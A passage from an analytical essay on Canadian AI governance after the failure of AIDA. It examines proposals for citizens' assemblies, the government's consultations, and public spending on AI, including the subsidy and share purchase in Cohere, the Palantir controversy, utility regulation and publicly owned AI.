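After AIDA died, Brandusescu focused more on what workers could do without a new law. She wrote a chapter called "Unions, Lawsuits and Whistleblowers" for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025). The institute also lists Sieber as a contributor. Brandusescu urges public servants to join unions and slow down their departments' adoption of AI, and she calls Canada's whistleblower protection among the worst in the world. She praises the American False Claims Act as it used to work, because it banned retaliation, gave whistleblowers access to competent lawyers and paid them a reward if their information led to enforcement. Such protections would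 make audits more reliable, since an employee may know about a problem that the company has hidden from the auditor.

### Public participation

Brandusescu told Hemmadi that there was "zero public consultation" before the government introduced AIDA. Afterwards, ISED held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27. Brandusescu and Sieber report that these were by invitation only and that just nine were with civil society, a count they take from the researcher Andrew Clement. The number of meetings does not measure influence, and some of the academics ISED met may have raised the same concerns, but civil society still had less than 3 percent of the meetings.

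Sieber and Brandusescu want an AI act to include a right to take part in decisions about developing and using AI. They list methods that others have already tried, including citizens' juries, permanent panels and citizens' assemblies. For a citizens' assembly, organisers usually choose people by lot so that the group resembles the population in age, income, region and other traits. Members hear from experts and from people affected by the issue, discuss the issue with facilitators' help, and then vote on recommendations. A citizens' jury does the same with fewer people and often a narrower question.

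Brandusescu and Sieber want the government to pay assembly members. Unpaid participation would favour people with money and free time. Lobbyists attend meetings as part of their jobs, while a cleaner or a single parent may lose wages or need childcare.

The brief recommends that the law explicitly give the government the power to ban or withdraw a system. But a minister could still hear an assembly's objections and do nothing. To address this, the law could require the regulator to review any system an assembly objects to and, by a fixed date, either suspend it or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would give the public real influence without letting a single vote shut down a system such as a hospital's diagnostic software overnight.

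Cohen and Suzor would add ways to challenge decisions after they are made. Whoever runs an assembly chooses the questions and can leave out any that threaten their plans. Even a well-run assembly may reach agreement because people who would have objected did not take part. Cohen and Suzor therefore want groups to be able to organise, get independent information and take their complaints to several bodies that can check each other.

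Their example is robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare debts, many of which people did not owe. A whistleblower helped start the media coverage, and complaints, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission exposed the scheme's errors and illegality. The case is a good argument against relying on one new regulator, however independent. It also shows that contesting a decision can be slow, since many people had suffered by the time the scheme ended.

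Delay is also the most serious objection to Brandusescu and Sieber's own plan. They defend slow regulation because AI will affect society so deeply that the discussion should be as broad as possible. In the same article by Hemmadi, Teresa Scassa, a law professor on the federal AI advisory council, likewise said there was "no prize" for being the first country with a framework. But more than three years after Brandusescu and Sieber called for a fresh start, Canada still has no comprehensive AI law, and AI has advanced very quickly in that time. AIDA would not have protected everyone immediately, since it left important details to later regulations, but Parliament could have improved it after passing it. It would make more sense to give a regulator emergency powers early and use slower public discussion for questions such as whether the police should use facial recognition at all.

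Sieber and Brandusescu respond to concerns about cost by arguing that early engagement is likely to be far more effective than dealing with the consequences later. This is plausible for a system like robodebt, but they don't compare the costs. A government could not afford an assembly for every chatbot, so it would have to reserve them for systems that affect many people or that people can't avoid.

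They also argue that participants don't need technical training, because they bring their own experience. A person whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud may know more about the appeals process than the engineer who built it. But an assembly can't use that experience to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities works. Ordinary people are well placed to decide which risks are acceptable, but they need independent experts to tell them how large the risks are.

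It is harder to decide who the public is, and Brandusescu and Sieber ask about refugees in particular. An assembly chosen by lot from the whole country might contain no refugees, even if it were discussing software for asylum claims. Organisers can reserve places for affected groups, but the number they choose may determine the result. Kenyan data workers are a still harder case, because Canadian policy affects them but no Canadian assembly would normally include them. Cohen and Suzor accept that different publics should be able to contest different decisions, which seems right, but someone still has to decide which public can contest which decision.

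### Canadian consultations since AIDA

The government's next attempt at consultation was a 30-day "national sprint" on its AI strategy in autumn 2025, alongside a 26-member task force. Fung reports in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that more than 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter against the sprint. Fung writes for OpenMedia, a digital rights group that also signed, and complains that the sprint included almost no questions about harms and risks. OpenMedia's own survey drew 3,020 responses, mostly from people worried about AI, but the survey was of the group's community, so the results don't represent Canadians in general.

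The government gave people more time in 2026. From 23 July to 23 September, anyone could answer an anonymous survey or send comments about AI transparency (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada*, 2026). The survey covered AI-generated content, people's right to know when they are dealing with AI, information about AI systems, serious incidents, and the tracking of AI agents. The department promised to publish a report on what it heard and said it might use AI tools to process the responses. Brandusescu and Sieber had argued that participants should be able to refuse generative AI summaries of their contributions.

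The survey was a clear improvement on AIDA, because the public could comment before the government settled on new rules. But it was about how to disclose information on AI and had no questions about which systems Canada should ban or withdraw. ISED, the department that promotes the industry, ran the survey and so still chose the questions.

OpenMedia (2026) welcomed the consultation but warned against treating disclosure as the answer to every problem. It also objected to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission proposed in Bill C-36, the government's new privacy bill. OpenMedia reads the bill as placing the commission under a ministry whose main interest is promoting investment in AI. Brandusescu and Sieber saw the same conflict of interest in AIDA.

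On 2 October 2026, the government announced a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on its AI strategy. Its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the council has people who take the risks of AI seriously. Its tasks include making AI safer, but also speeding up adoption and building "national champions".

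An open letter that month, AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, objected that none of the council's members clearly represented civil society or community organisations. It asked for seats for labour, disability groups, young people and others, and for a separate process with Indigenous governments. The new members would bring knowledge the council lacks and might stop some bad ideas early. Adding them would still fall short of what Brandusescu and Sieber mean by meaningful participation, because the council only advises ministers, who can ignore it.

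## What the public interest would demand of public investment in AI

A government that pays a company for AI can set conditions before it hands over the money, while the company still has a reason to agree. Brandusescu and Sieber think Canada has made poor use of this power. They object to paying companies without getting enough control or a fair share of the gains, though they do not oppose all public spending on AI.

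### How public money reaches AI

In September 2024, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau promoted a $2.4 billion AI package from that year's budget. It included $2 billion for computing capacity, meaning the chips and data centres that AI needs. Another $200 million was for start-ups and AI adoption in the regions, and $100 million was to help smaller businesses build AI products. It also included $50 million for workers whose jobs AI might disrupt, $50 million for a safety institute and $5.1 million for the office that would have enforced AIDA.

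Computing got about 83 percent of the money, workers 2 percent and the regulator 0.2 percent. Data centres cost far more than inspectors, so these shares do not prove that the priorities were wrong. But the regulator's office lost its purpose when AIDA failed to become law, while the government kept funding the industry.

The computing money goes to companies, researchers and the government itself. According to a ministerial briefing, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), up to $700 million supports private data centres and up to $300 million helps Canadian businesses pay for computing. The remaining $1 billion is for public computing infrastructure, including $705 million for a Canadian-owned supercomputer, so the programme is not entirely privatization.

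The government also buys AI. Its AI Source List names approved suppliers that federal departments can hire quickly. In August 2025, the government signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, to explore how Cohere's tools could improve public services.

In June 2026, the government published a new strategy, "AI for All". Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, reported $700 million more to help businesses pay for computing, $500 million for regional AI programmes, and a $500 million growth fund that can buy shares in Canadian AI companies. The safety institute got another $50 million. The strategy also includes $200 million each for a programme to improve health outcomes and for health data.

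*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* has a section on "shared prosperity", the standard Brandusescu and Sieber had used to criticize AIDA. The strategy keeps the leaked draft's target of up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and adds a forecast of a 3 percent increase in GDP worth nearly $200 billion. The two GDP figures are hard to reconcile, because Canada's economy produces a little over $3 trillion a year and 3 percent of that is about $100 billion. The $200 billion figure may add up several years or assume a much bigger economy, but the government's list of outcomes gives no period for it.

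Even if the forecasts are right, they cover the size of the gains and not who receives them. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent, but a business can adopt AI and keep all the savings. The government's best example is a Toronto hospital where unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after it began using an AI system that warns staff when patients are about to deteriorate. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed, but this is the right kind of evidence because it measures a benefit to patients.

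### Cohere and Palantir

In December 2024, the government announced that it would give Cohere up to $240 million. The Government of Canada (2025) finalised the award the following March as a contribution to a $725 million project. Cohere would get the computing it needed to compete with richer foreign companies, and a new data centre would also serve other Canadian firms. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said the project would help companies in heavily regulated industries that need to keep their data in Canada.

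Brandusescu and Sieber criticised the award mainly because of Cohere's connection to Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis software to armies, police and immigration agencies. They wrote that Cohere had partnered with Palantir to use its Foundry platform. In her 2025 paper on privatization, Brandusescu wrote instead that Palantir's customers got access to Cohere's models through Foundry. She cited the use of Palantir's systems in American immigration raids that separated families, among other abuses.

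Cohere denies having a partnership with Palantir. In June 2026 it said it had only taken part in a short pilot for a prospective customer, which ended in 2024 without revenue (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere says it is not working with Palantir*). The original report relied on a Palantir video that is no longer available. The evidence now fits a brief trial better than a lasting partnership, although the account of the trial comes from Cohere.

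This weakens the specific accusation, but Brandusescu complains more generally that the government has set no limits on the partnerships companies can enter after receiving public money. The government's own dealings with Palantir are better documented than Cohere's. McLauchlan reports that the Department of National Defence had paid Palantir $46.8 million by 2026, through amendments to a contract that started at $14.4 million.

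Brandusescu and Sieber also mention a lawsuit in which news publishers accused Cohere of "massive, systematic copyright infringement". The accusation was a good reason to ask about training data before paying for more training, even though it does not establish that Cohere broke the law. A government that funds Canadian culture could have required Cohere to disclose its sources or pay for licensed material.

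### Ownership

Brandusescu also worries that foreign companies will buy what Canadians have paid for. Google bought North, a Canadian start-up that had received public investment. ServiceNow, an American software company, bought Element AI for $230 million after the federal and Quebec governments had funded it heavily. Some of what the public paid for survives such a sale, since workers keep their skills and some start new companies. But the patents and future profits may leave the country, and the public has no claim on them unless the government negotiated one.

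The government has since tried to solve this problem by becoming a shareholder. On 29 October 2026 it announced that it would buy up to $1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. In *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada describes the purchase as a commercial investment alongside private investors. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, defended such stakes as a way to keep leading AI companies in Canada.

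If a company succeeds, the public can gain much more from owning shares in it than from giving it a subsidy. Suppose the government gives a company a $100 million subsidy, which the company must repay without interest. The public can get back at most $100 million. If the government instead buys 10 percent of the company for $100 million, and the company grows to be worth $10 billion, the stake is worth $1 billion. But if the company sells for $230 million, as Element AI did, the stake is worth only $23 million.

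Owning shares does not necessarily give the government control. The investment is part of a financing round that values Cohere at $35.7 billion, so the government's stake would probably be around 4 percent. The government could not block a foreign takeover with so few votes unless it also had special rights. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the state corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose its terms. Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada and create at least 1,000 technical jobs there, but opposition politicians have asked what happens if the company breaks these promises.

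Sieber and Brandusescu also asked why Cohere needed public money when it could attract billions from private investors. The government could answer that private investors do not care whether Cohere stays in Canada, so the government has to pay for that itself. That is reasonable if the contract requires Cohere to stay. Otherwise, the public is taking an investor's risk without getting the main thing it wanted.

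Owning shares also gives the government a financial interest in Cohere's success while it writes AI rules and buys AI products, which makes the old conflict at ISED worse. Patrick Pichette, the government's digital transformation chief, was on Cohere's board until he took the job. He told members of Parliament that he would stay out of government business involving Cohere (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). His recusal helps with contracts for Cohere, but decisions about its competitors or general standards for buying AI could affect the company just as much.

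### Public-private partnerships and Current AI

In a public-private partnership, a government and companies share the funding, delivery or oversight of a public task. Brandusescu and Sieber expect AI partnerships to set standards and risk levels, put voluntary codes into practice and evaluate new models. They worry that companies will dominate because companies know more than officials and want to maximise profit, while officials are supposed to answer to the public.

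For example, a company might help officials choose the tests for its own model. Even if every test it suggests is sensible, it can leave out the ones it knows the model will fail. Officials who depend on the company for information may never notice, and each partnership gives them less reason to build their own expertise. Brandusescu and Sieber call this the "hollowing out of government".

Companies also have a good argument for partnerships, because they understand their models best and a government that refuses to work with them may test the models less well. On a panel in Paris, OpenAI's Sasha Baker argued that private testers and a network of safety institutes could do much more testing together. The government can accept this help without giving up control if it chooses the tests, employs people who can understand the results, and can publish those results without the company's permission.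 The new federal strategy includes a fellowship programme to hire technical experts who can evaluate AI systems. This would reduce the government's disadvantage in expertise if the government pays them enough to stay.

Current AI, the foundation for public interest AI that began at the Paris summit, has $400 million. Brandusescu and Sieber published their complaint about data infrastructure for smaller businesses within a week of the summit, so they were judging the promises made there, not the foundation's later grants. Data infrastructure can also help people outside business, as when a good dataset in a neglected language helps schools and hospitals whose needs commercial developers ignore. Whether it does would depend on who can use the data and whether the people it describes have agreed to its use.

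### The five conditions applied to the Cohere award

Züger and Asghari wrote their five conditions for AI systems, not subsidies. The assessment below applies those conditions to the $240 million award of 2024, which neither they nor Brandusescu and Sieber have done.

The government publicly justified the award by arguing that Canadian companies need computing in Canada and that public money would attract private investment. But the condition also requires an argument that the project is better than the alternatives, such as spending the $240 million on the public supercomputer. The government did not compare the project with any alternatives in its announcement.

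The sovereignty argument is also weaker than it sounds. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*, CoreWeave, an American company, builds and operates the data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, where Cohere is the main tenant. In its 2026 strategy, the government insists that essential AI infrastructure must operate under Canadian control and law. The data centre is subject to Canadian law, but CoreWeave controls its operation.

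Cohere and CoreWeave clearly gain. Other Canadian firms may gain too, but the official record, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, does not specify how much computing they will get or at what price. The record lists the award as "partially conditionally repayable", so taxpayers may recover some of it, but does not give the conditions. The agreement's full title includes an "annotator workforce", the kind of data workers Brandusescu and Sieber want to protect, but the description and expected results do not include these workers.

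As for public deliberation, the government held consultations on its computing programmes in the summer of 2024. These were useful, but consulting people on a programme does not tell them which company will get the money or where it will build. The data centre still had no exact location when BetaKit published *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*, so nobody could have consulted its neighbours before the government announced the award. Hubert (2026) argues in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short* that the choice of a site comes very late, after companies have decided what AI is for. Public investment gives the public one of its few chances to take part earlier.

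The condition on technical safeguards is hard to apply to a subsidy, because the accuracy and privacy of Cohere's models depend on how customers use them. The government could still have made the money conditional on independent testing.

Outsiders can see the award's size, purpose and end date in April 2049, as well as a short environmental assessment. The assessment found that the project may indirectly increase greenhouse gas emissions, but it gives no estimate of the emissions or water use. To judge whether the award was worth it, outsiders would also need the repayment conditions, the promised results and regular reports on whether Cohere achieved them. Some commercial details may need to stay secret, but an independent auditor could check those and publish a conclusion.

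The award does best on public justification and worst on deliberation and openness. It could still bring large benefits to Canada, but the public would have trouble finding out whether it did.

### Conditions, taxes and utilities

In her paper on privatization, Brandusescu wants governments to publish clear criteria for investing in technology companies, along with goals and performance targets. She also wants a public register of free software trials in government, because these trials escape the usual purchasing rules. A free trial can become expensive if staff come to depend on the product and the department feels it must buy it. A register would cost little and let others object before that happens.

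She would also create a list of companies linked to human rights abuses and remove Palantir from the AI Source List. Refusing to buy from a company is easier to defend than banning it from the country, since a government can choose its suppliers as any customer can. But "linked to" could cover almost any company that has sold software to a customer that commits abuses. The list would need a clear standard of evidence, a right of appeal and a way for companies to be removed if they change their behaviour.

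Brandusescu and Sieber also propose taxes on AI companies, including ones smaller than the technology giants. Taxing successful companies, unlike investing in them, doesn't require the government to pick winners beforehand. The government can then spend the money on people who own no shares and never use AI. But companies can book profits abroad or pass the cost on to customers. Canada also has limited power to impose such taxes alone. It withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

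Their most ambitious idea is to turn some AI companies and their foundation models, the large models that others build products on, into public utilities. A regulator would control prices and guarantee equal access and transparency, as many governments do with electricity. This could protect businesses and public services from a supplier that suddenly raises its prices or cuts them off.

Price regulation can also encourage waste. Suppose a company has invested $2 billion in its model and data centres, and the regulator lets it charge enough to cover its running costs and earn 8 percent on its investment. Its permitted profit is $160 million a year. If it builds another $1 billion of data centres, its permitted profit rises to $240 million, even if customers do not need them. The regulator has to reject unnecessary spending, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

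Utility regulation makes the most sense when one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could, as with water pipes. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that the huge cost of computing has made the largest AI developers "de facto monopolies". But these companies still compete with each other, and Canada could not set the prices that American ones charge worldwide. It might do better to start with publicly funded data centres, where it could require fair prices and equal access as a condition of funding.

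### Publicly owned AI

The American security expert Bruce Schneier is among those who have proposed publicly owned AI for Canada. Public ownership goes further than regulating a private company as a utility, because a public body would own the model. It could publish how the model works, give universities and small firms cheap access, and keep any savings for the public. It would also not need to sell as much AI as possible to satisfy shareholders.

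Canada has started with the hardware. In April 2026, it invited applications for its public supercomputer programme (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026), and the strategy promises the machine by 2031. By then, commercial companies will probably have much more computing power, so a public model would be unlikely to match the best private ones. It would not need to match them for many tasks, such as sorting documents or translating forms.

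Sieber questions whether governments should use AI at all for many of their tasks, whoever owns it. A publicly owned model could fail in child protection just as a private one could. Public ownership could even make officials less willing to stop using AI, because abandoning a system that cost taxpayers billions would be embarrassing.

The two positions are compatible if a government decides separately whether to own AI and where to use it. Sieber herself accepts AI for tasks like planning bus routes, and a public model might be the best choice there. It would be safer if the agency that builds the model did not also decide which departments use it, for the same reason that Brandusescu and Sieber did not want ISED to regulate the industry it promotes.
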